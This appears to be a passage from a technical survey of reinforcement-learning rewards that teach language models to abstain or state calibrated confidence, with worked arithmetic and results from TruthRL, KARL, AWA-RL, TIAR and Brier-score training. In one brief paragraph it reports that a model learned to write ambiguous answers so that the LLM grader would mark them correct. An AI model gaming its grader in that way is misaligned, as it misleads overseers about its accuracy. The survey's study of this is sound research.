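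*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, found that reasoning models hallucinated more often than others, but that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. Reasoning models were better at abstaining when asked whether a thing existed, and worse when a question assumed it did by asking for a date or a place. Generating more tokens when answering therefore can't explain a general rise in guessing. The differences must come largely from how developers trained the models, though training includes much more than the final reward.

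### How large the effect is

Measured abstention fell by one or two points in the Tülu models, 22 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on word problems, and 32.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. The drops differ partly because the models abstained at different rates before training. If a model abstains on a share a of questions and then answers them all, with probability p of being right, its error rate rises by a(1 − p), which can't exceed a. If a model seldom abstains, its error rate can rise only slightly this way, and better recall can outweigh the rise, as it did for Llama.

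This fits the rise in error rate from o1 to o3, which was much larger on PersonQA, where o1 had often abstained, than on SimpleQA. A binary reward on factual questions could produce a change that large, but an effect the size of Tülu's would explain almost none of it.

The size of the effect in a commercial model depends on details that frontier developers keep private, including how many of the training questions concern facts, how many have no answer, how often the starting model abstains, and how much reward an abstention gets. The open experiments mostly used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and short training runs. The largest model with a clean before-and-after comparison, the 70B Tülu, lost one point of abstention recall.

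## Training rewards that give abstention a value

If models guess because training rewards "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer, rewarding it more should make them guess less. The simplest such design is a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The same eight responses (one correct, three abstentions and four wrong) now have an average reward of (1 − 4)/8 = −0.375. Their advantages, before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation of about 0.70, are as follows.

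| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | +1.375 | +1.375 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | +0.375 | +1.125 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.625 | −2.5 |

Under the binary reward, each abstention received −0.125, and a phrase shared by all five attempts gained 0.375 in total. Under the new reward, that phrase loses 1.125, and a phrase shared by the three abstentions gains 1.125.

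If a share p of the attempts is correct, an attempt's average advantage minus an abstention's is 2p − 1, compared with p under the binary reward. In the example, p is 0.2, so an attempt's average advantage is 0.6 lower than an abstention's. The difference changes sign at p = 0.5, the confidence threshold for an error penalty of L = 1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold.

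The three-way reward also works where the binary reward gives no signal. Suppose a group of eight responses contains three abstentions, five wrong answers and no correct ones, as will often happen with a question about an obscure birthday. Under the three-way reward the average is −0.625, so each abstention gets an advantage of +0.625 and each error −0.375. The model must still produce at least one abstention, because if all eight responses are wrong, every reward is −1 and every advantage is zero.

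### What TruthRL found

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the two rewards. It trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. A larger language model judged the answers. The binary baseline gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. Because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, this has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0.

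The table shows Llama's results on CRAG when it could read the web pages. The last column, which the paper calls truthfulness, is accuracy minus error rate, the same as the score at L = 1.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

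The paper's headline result, a fall in errors from 43.5% to 19.4%, compares the trained model with the untrained one. Part of that fall would have come from any training that improved accuracy. Compared with the model trained on the binary reward, the model trained on the three-way reward had an error rate 20.1 percentage points lower and accuracy 3.7 points lower. If a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, the three-way model therefore scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.18. Other papers give different figures for the same work. Pan and colleagues, for instance, report a 19.1% reduction in hallucination, which matches neither comparison.

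Accuracy also fell on benchmarks other than CRAG. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested both models on four benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents, and in all sixteen combinations the three-way reward gave lower accuracy than the binary one and a higher score at L = 1. Some of the losses in accuracy were large. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen with documents answered 59.2% of questions correctly under the binary reward and 43.9% under the three-way reward, while its errors fell from 39.1% to 10.7%.

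On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the binary model was wrong nearly every time, while the three-way model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%. Its extra abstentions on this subset therefore mostly replaced wrong answers. We would expect this if the model had learned to recognize which questions it could not answer, but a model that abstained often on all questions would look similar here. The three-way model's 56.6% accuracy on the full set is better evidence that it was not abstaining indiscriminately.

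An abstention's advantage is negative only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones in its group. The paper is therefore slightly wrong to label every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer "anti-abstention" on the grounds that abstaining is penalized there. The group of eight above has a correct answer, and abstentions still gain in it. Abstention did decline during training in the groups with this label, presumably because the model was right more often than wrong in many of them.

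The gains were smaller for larger models. On CRAG, errors fell from 45.4% to 16.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B's errors fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. These comparisons all use the untrained model as the baseline, so they don't separate the effect of the three-way reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

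Wei, Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's models on the same four benchmarks. The published scores imply that o3 answered about 67% of questions correctly, got 33% wrong and abstained on fewer than 1%. GPT-5 abstained on about 7% and got 28% wrong. The trained 70B model made fewer errors than either, but both OpenAI models scored higher at L = 1 because they answered far more questions correctly.

### Turning the abstention reward up and down

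Nothing requires an abstention to be worth exactly 0. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, then answering earns 2p − 1 on average, and it beats abstaining when

p > (1 + a)/2.

The corresponding error penalty is L = (1 + a)/(1 − a). Jha and colleagues varied a in experiments on medical exam questions. Both models stopped abstaining when a was −0.5. The table adds results for higher values of a and lists the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses in that order.

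| Abstention reward a | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but Granite's abstention rate climbed from 7% to 100% over a range in which Qwen's reached only 41%. The same reward can therefore make one model cautious and stop another from answering at all.

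Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce errors without badly hurting accuracy. For Qwen, this holds against the run at −0.5, but the comparison with the untrained model is less favorable. When given the option to say "I don't know", the untrained model was right on 65.4% of questions and wrong on 27.3%, which gives a score of 38.1 with an error penalty of L = 1. The best trained version scored 37.7. Training improved the score only at higher penalties. At L = 1.86, the penalty that matches a = 0.3, the trained model scores about 29 and the untrained one about 15. The test set had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

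The reward did not increase abstention when the model almost never abstained before training. On MATH, a set of competition problems with open answers, the untrained Granite model abstained on 0.03% of questions. Training with a = −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained. The algorithm had practically no abstentions to reinforce, which Jha and colleagues describe as a failure of exploration.

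To give the model examples of abstention, they first fine-tuned it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a = −0.5. The resulting model got 35% of questions right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They report that this cut errors by 28 points and accuracy by about 10, which is true relative to the untrained model. Relative to plain reinforcement learning, which got 66% right and 34% wrong, the extra fine-tuning stage reduced errors by 8 points and accuracy by 31. This is worthwhile only if L is above about 3.9.

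*TruthRL* contains a smaller sweep on CRAG, with a less sensitive model.

| Abstention reward a | Matching L | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei, Yang and colleagues justify setting the abstention reward to 0 by pointing to its top score at L = 1. But a reward of 0 trains the model for exactly that penalty, so it should score highest there. At L = 3, the penalty that corresponds to a reward of 0.5, the model trained with that reward scores highest. The sweep supports the threshold formula better than it supports any single abstention reward.

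### One model for every level of risk

A fixed reward trains a model to answer above a single confidence threshold, but a trivia app and a medical service would need different thresholds. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model to adapt to a user-chosen threshold t. For each training question, they picked t at random between 0 and 1. The prompt stated t and the scoring rule, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake.

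As t approaches 1, that penalty grows without limit. Multiplying all three rewards by 2(1 − t) and then adding 2t − 1 keeps them within bounds:

- a correct answer earns 2(1 − t) + 2t − 1 = 1;
- an abstention earns 0 + 2t − 1 = 2t − 1;
- a wrong answer earns −2t + 2t − 1 = −1.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, then a model with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. This is more than it earns by abstaining exactly when p > t. At t = 0.5 abstaining earns 0, as in the ordinary three-way reward, and at t = 0.75 it earns 0.5.

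The arithmetic is sound, but training with the stated threshold and penalty didn't work in preliminary runs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold t the prompt gave. Even at t = 0, where wrong guesses aren't penalized, it abstained so often that it was less accurate than a model trained with a binary reward. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the randomly changing thresholds, which they say made the reward a noisy training signal.

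They therefore dropped the threshold from the prompt and had the model write an answer followed by a confidence c between 0 and 1. Software can then show the answer if c is at least t and withhold it otherwise. The reward is the average of the rescaled reward over all values of t. For thresholds below c the answer is shown, earning 1 or −1, and for thresholds above c it is withheld, earning 2t − 1. Averaged over t from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

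c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²,

and a wrong answer earns

−c + (c − c²) = −c².

A model that states confidence c and has a real chance p of being right receives an average reward of 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p. With p = 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 earns −0.27. Exaggerating confidence therefore lowers the model's average reward, and the model never has to decide whether to abstain.

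Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME, an American school competition. When it answered every problem, the model trained with the confidence reward got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% for the model trained with a binary reward, so the confidence reward did not reduce accuracy. Its confidence was also a much better guide to whether an answer was correct. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it had higher confidence in the correct one about 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the binary model and 71% for GPT-5.

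GPT-5 is still more reliable overall than the small model. At L = 1, it scores about 40 points per 100 problems because it solved 68% of them, while the trained small model scores about 18, up from −25 with the binary reward. Wu and colleagues report how often each model made the right decision at a threshold of 0.5, either showing a correct answer or withholding a wrong one. The score at L = 1 is that rate minus the share of answers that were wrong before any were withheld.

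The same team extended the method to the steps of a solution. The model gives each step its own confidence, but the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, so the step confidences have to be combined into one number. Multiplying them hides overconfidence in individual steps, because ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution. That is a sensible figure for a solution that is probably wrong, even though every step was rated likely to be correct. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step. After training with that rule, the model gave a correct step higher confidence than an incorrect one in 79% of pairs, up from 62% before training.

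### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, adjusted the abstention reward to the difficulty of each question instead of to the user's tolerance for risk. They worked with search agents, models that query Wikipedia over several turns before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, starts by running a version of the agent trained without abstention on every training question to estimate p, its chance of getting that question right. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention, before a correction described below, earns

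1 − p^γ.

When γ = 1, abstaining on a question with p = 0.3 earns 0.7, while attempting it earns 0.3 on average. At this setting, abstaining earns more than attempting whenever p is below 0.5. But giving up takes a few words while a search can take up to 20 turns, so agents increasingly give up. To counteract this, Zhang and colleagues set γ, which they call the "courage" factor, below 1. At γ = 0.2, abstaining on the same question earns only about 0.21, less than the average for an attempt, so the agent should search.

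Their explanation compares the abstention reward, 1 − p^γ, with p^γ, but an attempt earns p on average. The break-even point is therefore where p = 1 − p^γ, or about 0.25 at γ = 0.2. The estimate of p also stays fixed while the agent improves. If the agent's success rate on a question rises from 30% to 60%, the abstention reward stays at 0.21, although an attempt now earns nearly three times as much on average.

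The correction is a penalty that depends on how often the agent abstains across a batch of training responses. The expected abstention rate is 1 minus the average of p^γ over the batch's questions. If that rate is 25% but the agent abstains on 40%, the formula lowers the 0.21 reward to about −0.03, which is less than a wrong answer earns. If the agent abstains on only 10%, the penalty becomes a bonus and the reward rises to about 0.69. In training, a moving average smooths these adjustments so that one unusual batch doesn't change the reward sharply.

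The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over three benchmarks of questions that need several searches. The agent had first learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model. The "wrong" column and the score at L = 1 are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
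| None (binary) | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 29.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 |

At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL made about as many errors as the fixed reward of 0.2 and got 4 more questions in 100 right. The more cautious settings, a fixed reward of 0.6 and AWA-RL at γ = 1, score practically the same as each other at L = 1. Zhang and colleagues call γ = 0.2 the best setting because it has the highest F-score, 0.585. As with SimpleQA's F-score, a guess raises this score whenever its chance of being right is above about half the current score, here 29%. A user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one should prefer γ = 1.

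The fixed rewards did much worse when the agent skipped the imitation stage. Even a 0.05-point reward for abstaining led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 avoided this abstention collapse, with 45.9% correct answers, 29.5% wrong answers and 24.6% abstentions. The next section covers this kind of collapse.

### Gains beyond the training questions

The table below compares the designs. Each arrow runs from a comparison model's result to the result of the model trained with the new reward. The comparison model was trained with a binary reward in all but two rows. Jha and colleagues had no binary-reward model, so their row starts from the run at a = −0.5, which never abstained. The SimpleQA row starts from the untrained model. Rewards are listed in the order right, abstaining, wrong.

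| Work and model | Rewards | Threshold | Test | Errors | Accuracy | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Yang and colleagues, Llama 8B | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | CRAG, as in training | 39.5% → 19.4% | 60.3% → 56.6% | 20.8 → 37.2 |
| Wei, Yang and colleagues, Llama 8B | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | Three other question sets | 50.4% → 18.6% | 49.5% → 40.3% | −0.9 → 21.8 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 1, 0.3, −1 | 0.65 | Medical exams, as in training | 39.3% → 10.3% | 60.6% → 48.0% | 21.3 → 37.7 |
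| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 2c − c² if right, −c² if wrong | Set afterwards; 0.5 here | BeyondAIME, maths as in training | Not given | 36.1% → 39.5% if always answering | −25 → 18 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Same | Same | SimpleQA, new domain | At least 80% → at most 46% | 6.2% → 5.8% if always answering | −80 → −40 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 1, 1 − p^0.2 less a penalty, 0 | About 0.25 | Three question sets, two used in training | 43.6% → 27.9% | 55.2% → 52.9% | 11.6 → 25.0 |

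The second row is the best evidence that the habit transfers. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but errors fell even more on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, though accuracy also dropped by 9 points. All three consist of short factual questions, so these results show transfer only to new questions of a familiar kind. On GSM8K, the school mathematics set, the three-way model was wrong on 12.7% of problems, down from 16.3% before training. It abstained on only 2.7%, so it had at least not learned to abstain on everything unfamiliar. The paper gives no GSM8K result for the binary reward.

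Wu and colleagues tested transfer to a more distant domain, from mathematics to SimpleQA, and describe the result as a transferable skill that rivals frontier models. Training roughly halved the share of wrong answers that pass a 0.5 confidence threshold, which is a large gain over the untrained model, but the confidence is still poor in absolute terms. The model would answer about 6% of the questions correctly, so withholding every answer would have been the correct decision 94% of the time. Relying on the model's own confidence led to the correct decision 54% of the time. The model's score of −40 is also well below the 0 it would get by withholding every answer. Wu and colleagues also tried using the internal estimate of success that the PPO algorithm maintains during training as the confidence. This estimate was the best calibrated of all on BeyondAIME, but it was worse than the stated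 confidence on SimpleQA.

The averages for AWA-RL are inconclusive on this point because two of the three test sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, also supplied the training questions. Jha and colleagues tested each model only on the dataset they trained it on.

An outside test found a more modest benefit from the three-way reward. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 656 CRAG questions with the +1, 0, −1 reward, then ran it on AbstentionBench, where most questions lack an answer for reasons other than the model's ignorance. They compared it with R-Tuning, which uses ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before the training. In the original paper's tests with retrieved documents, the three-way reward had beaten R-Tuning by 34 points at L = 1. On AbstentionBench, its F-score for abstention was 2 to 5 points higher than R-Tuning's on most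 of the question types shown and level with it on questions of opinion.

Pan and colleagues did one short training run per method and didn't report the untrained model's scores, so it is unknown how much the training helped. On word problems with missing information, the three-way model was nearly always justified when it abstained, but it still answered about a third of the problems that had no answer.

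## How abstention rewards fail, and the repairs proposed

A reward that values abstaining above a wrong answer can teach a model to stop answering, a failure called abstention collapse. Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, including many it could have answered correctly, and learned nothing more.

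### How a model stops answering

Collapse begins with questions that are too hard. Suppose a model answers one of them wrong six times (reward −1) and abstains twice (reward 0). The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Under a binary reward, two correct answers among eight responses would each have the same advantage as these abstentions, so GRPO strengthens the abstentions as much as it would strengthen correct answers.

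A smaller reward for abstaining doesn't weaken the push toward abstaining. If a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so an abstention worth −0.9 gets the same advantage as one worth 0. This may be why even a tiny abstention reward led Zhang and colleagues' search agents to abstain on nearly every question.

Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to find out how common such groups are. They excluded groups that have no direct effect on abstention, such as those with only right and wrong answers. Among the rest, groups with errors and abstentions but no correct answer were the most common, so most of the early training signal about abstention favors abstaining.

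As the model abstains more, fewer of its groups contain a correct answer. If a model always tries and is right 20% of the time, 83% of its groups of eight responses contain at least one correct answer. If it tries a quarter of the time, 34% do, and if it tries one time in twenty, only 8% do. A correct answer among abstentions has a large positive advantage, but it becomes rare. Once all eight responses are abstentions, every advantage is zero and the model gets no signal. A model that guesses wrongly eight times under a binary reward gets no signal either, but it keeps guessing and may later get an answer right, which a model that has stopped trying can't do.

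### Tying the reward to what the model knows

Gao and colleagues blame the fixed reward, which does not depend on what the model knows. Their method, KARL, uses each group of responses to test that knowledge. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1.

In the group with one correct answer, three abstentions and four errors, each abstention had an advantage of +0.375 under the three-way reward, before division by the standard deviation. Under KARL's reward the group average is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of −0.25 and the correct answer has +1.75. The model therefore learns to keep trying a question even when only one of its eight responses was correct.

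This lowers the confidence threshold. When the other seven responses all attempt the question, an abstention earns +1 with probability (1 − p)⁷ and an attempt earns +1 with probability p. These probabilities are equal at p ≈ 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the three-way reward. The threshold rises as the model abstains more, to about 0.32 if three of the others attempt and 0.5 if only one does.

KARL's reward makes no difference in groups without a correct answer, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the gap between an abstention worth +1 and one worth 0. Since these groups start a collapse, Gao and colleagues also split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, under which a group without a correct answer has no effect on training, and the other half use KARL's reward. In the second, every question uses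 KARL's reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

The table gives their results on Natural Questions. The scores at L = 1 are calculated from the published shares.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 59.8 |
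| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | 51.3 |

Gao and colleagues report that KARL raised Llama's accuracy by 4 points and lowered its error rate by 38.6 points compared with the untrained model. But compared with the binary reward, KARL lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and the error rate by 27 points. Which model is best depends on the error penalty, L. KARL's Llama scores highest when L is between about 0.5 and 1.5, and its Qwen when L is between about 0.28 and 0.75. The binary reward does better below those ranges, and the three-way reward does better above them.

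The last column, Rely, is the measure Gao and colleagues prefer. With T, F and U as the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses, it is

(1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T.

A model that abstains on every question scores 0 on Rely, the same as a model that answers every question wrong. Rely therefore ranks Qwen's three-way model below its binary model, although only the three-way model gives more right answers than wrong ones.

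Most of the improvement over the three-way reward seems to come from the first stage. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward alone from the start, Llama was right on 36.0% of questions and abstained on 50.0%, close to the three-way results. When they used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because it no longer produced abstentions for the second stage to reinforce.

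The choice of training questions also mattered. When KARL trained Llama on questions it could already answer about 90% of the time, the model learned almost nothing about abstaining. It abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

Gao and colleagues also found that a model can exploit the grader. When the grader, itself a language model, classified every response as correct, wrong or abstaining, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous answers. The grader marked these as correct if they contained the right name and as abstaining if they didn't, so the model avoided the error penalty. The researchers now check for set phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining responses to the grader.

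Pan and colleagues proposed a repair called TIAR, which keeps the three-way reward but adjusts the advantage of each abstention after GRPO has calculated it. It adds 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that are correct. If 90% of attempts succeed, each abstention's advantage falls by 0.8. If every attempt fails, it rises by 1, even though it is already positive. TIAR therefore encourages abstention most on the hardest questions, whereas the first stage of KARL ignores half of the groups in which every attempt fails. Gao and colleagues hold such groups responsible for collapse.

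Changing only the advantage leaves the training signal for correct answers intact. Raising the abstention reward itself increases the group average, which reduces the advantage of every correct answer. When Pan and colleagues tried this, the model was 0.76 points less accurate than with the plain three-way reward.

The evidence that TIAR helps is thin. According to its abstract, TIAR has the best F-scores in five of AbstentionBench's six categories. In the published table, which shows one data set per category, it is first or tied for first in two of six for Llama 3.1 8B and three of six for Qwen3 8B. It beat the three-way reward on 17 of 31 data sets, little better than chance.

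Pan and colleagues trained each model once, for 20 steps, and their results suggest that single runs vary a lot. On questions whose answers change over time, Llama's accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with the adjustment scaled by 0.3 and 56% with it scaled by 0.5. There is no obvious reason for a small adjustment to do so much worse than both none and a larger one. TIAR didn't collapse, but neither did the plain three-way reward in the same experiment.

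### Why questions the model can answer go silent too

Groups full of errors explain why a model abstains on hard questions, where abstaining is often the right choice, but not why it also abstains on easy ones, where abstentions have a negative advantage. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and show why the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the starting model, doesn't prevent collapse.

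Let s be the probability that the model attempts a question, written as s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the model's inclination to answer. Training changes v. If answering earns m points on average, where m = p − (1 − p)L, the reward pushes v with a force of

s(1 − s) × m.

When m is negative, v falls. The penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with a force of

s(1 − s) × β × (v₀ − v),

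where β is the weight of the penalty. The pull should grow as the model drifts away, but it contains the same factor s(1 − s) as the push. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model stops answering, both forces fade together.

The two forces cancel only when β(v₀ − v) equals the average loss from answering. Suppose a model initially answers 88% of questions (v₀ ≈ 2), loses 0.3 points per answer on average, and trains with β = 0.01. The forces then balance at v ≈ −28, where the model would answer fewer than one question in a trillion. Training would take a very long time to reach that point, because v changes more and more slowly.

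If v could move independently for each question, it would fall on hard questions and rise on easy ones, which is what the threshold rule requires. Che and colleagues prove that such a model doesn't collapse. In their account, collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average, so the average chance of being right is below the threshold t.
- The questions share a common setting for the inclination to answer, and the model's signal for telling easy questions from hard ones can raise that inclination only by a limited amount. A fall caused by hard questions then drags down the easy ones.
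- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

When a model collapses into always abstaining, its training chart can look like progress. Its average reward is negative when it answers everything and zero when it abstains on everything, so the reward curve rises towards zero as it abstains more.

GRPO adds a further problem once abstentions dominate. If only one response in a group of eight attempts an answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The effective penalty is then L = 1, so GRPO would train the model to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, even under a rule with L = 4.5, which should make it abstain below 82%.

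Che and colleagues tested the explanation on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mix of easy and hard factual questions. They forced the first token of every response to be either a signal to answer or a signal to refuse, which let them directly read the probability of answering. They also replaced GRPO with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to rule out that division as the cause.

On 500 questions that the model knew well and that weren't in the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers made it respond. In a paired run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result, which is strong evidence that the reward on hard questions made the model stop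 answering easy ones.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000. The median probability of answering the well-known questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many of them.

These results seem to conflict with the three-way reward's successes in the previous section. Che and colleagues reply that the studies by Wei, Yang and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues both used L = 1, so GRPO's change to the penalty made no difference. They add that those studies' training questions, some with retrieved documents, may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

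The published figures fit this reply. Before training, Wei, Yang and colleagues' Llama was right more often than wrong on CRAG, so answering gained points at L = 1. Gao and colleagues' Llama was wrong more often than right on Natural Questions, so answering lost points, and this was the model that collapsed. Jha and colleagues' medical models show the same pattern. With an abstention reward of 0, Granite, which could answer fewer of the questions correctly, abstained far more than Qwen.

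Che and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theory. Their proofs cover simplified models, not an ordinary transformer in which answers and refusals share all their parameters. Their experiments use such a transformer, but they force a choice at the first token and use a mixture of questions built to meet the theory's first condition. Nobody has yet tested the theory on a model that can word its refusals freely.

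### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. Their model states a confidence with every answer, as Wu and colleagues' model did, and they apply the threshold only after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had published the same reward formula as Wu and colleagues five months earlier, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They reached it by adding the Brier score to the binary reward.

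The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, measures how far a stated probability is from the actual outcome. If a model states confidence q, its score is (q − 1)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
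|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true probability that the answer is correct and q is the model's stated confidence. This penalty is lowest when q equals p, and misstating confidence by some amount adds the square of that amount to it.

On its own, the Brier score would reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence, which earns a perfect 0. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract it from the binary reward, which gives an average of

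p² − (q − p)².

With truthful confidence, an answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average and one that is 40% likely earns 0.16, so the model should also give its best answer. The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score here, because an answer that is 50% likely to be right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average even if the model is truthful, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer.

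Che and colleagues see a weakness in weighting correctness and the Brier score equally, because the average reward, p², hardly changes when p is small. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the binary reward. They recommend giving correctness more weight so that the model still gains from improving on hard questions.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and, separately, on HotpotQA with some of the paragraphs containing the answer removed. The calibration errors in the table are the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and "other tests" are data sets outside the training domain.

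| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
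| Mathematics, correctness plus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on the training tasks by less than a point and greatly improved calibration. On the other tests, the Brier-trained model's confidence was still off by 21 to 25 points on average, and the model trained with the binary reward was worse calibrated than the untrained model. Prompting the binary-reward model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the Brier reward.

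A low calibration error doesn't by itself make a model good at abstaining. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For the model trained on HotpotQA, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

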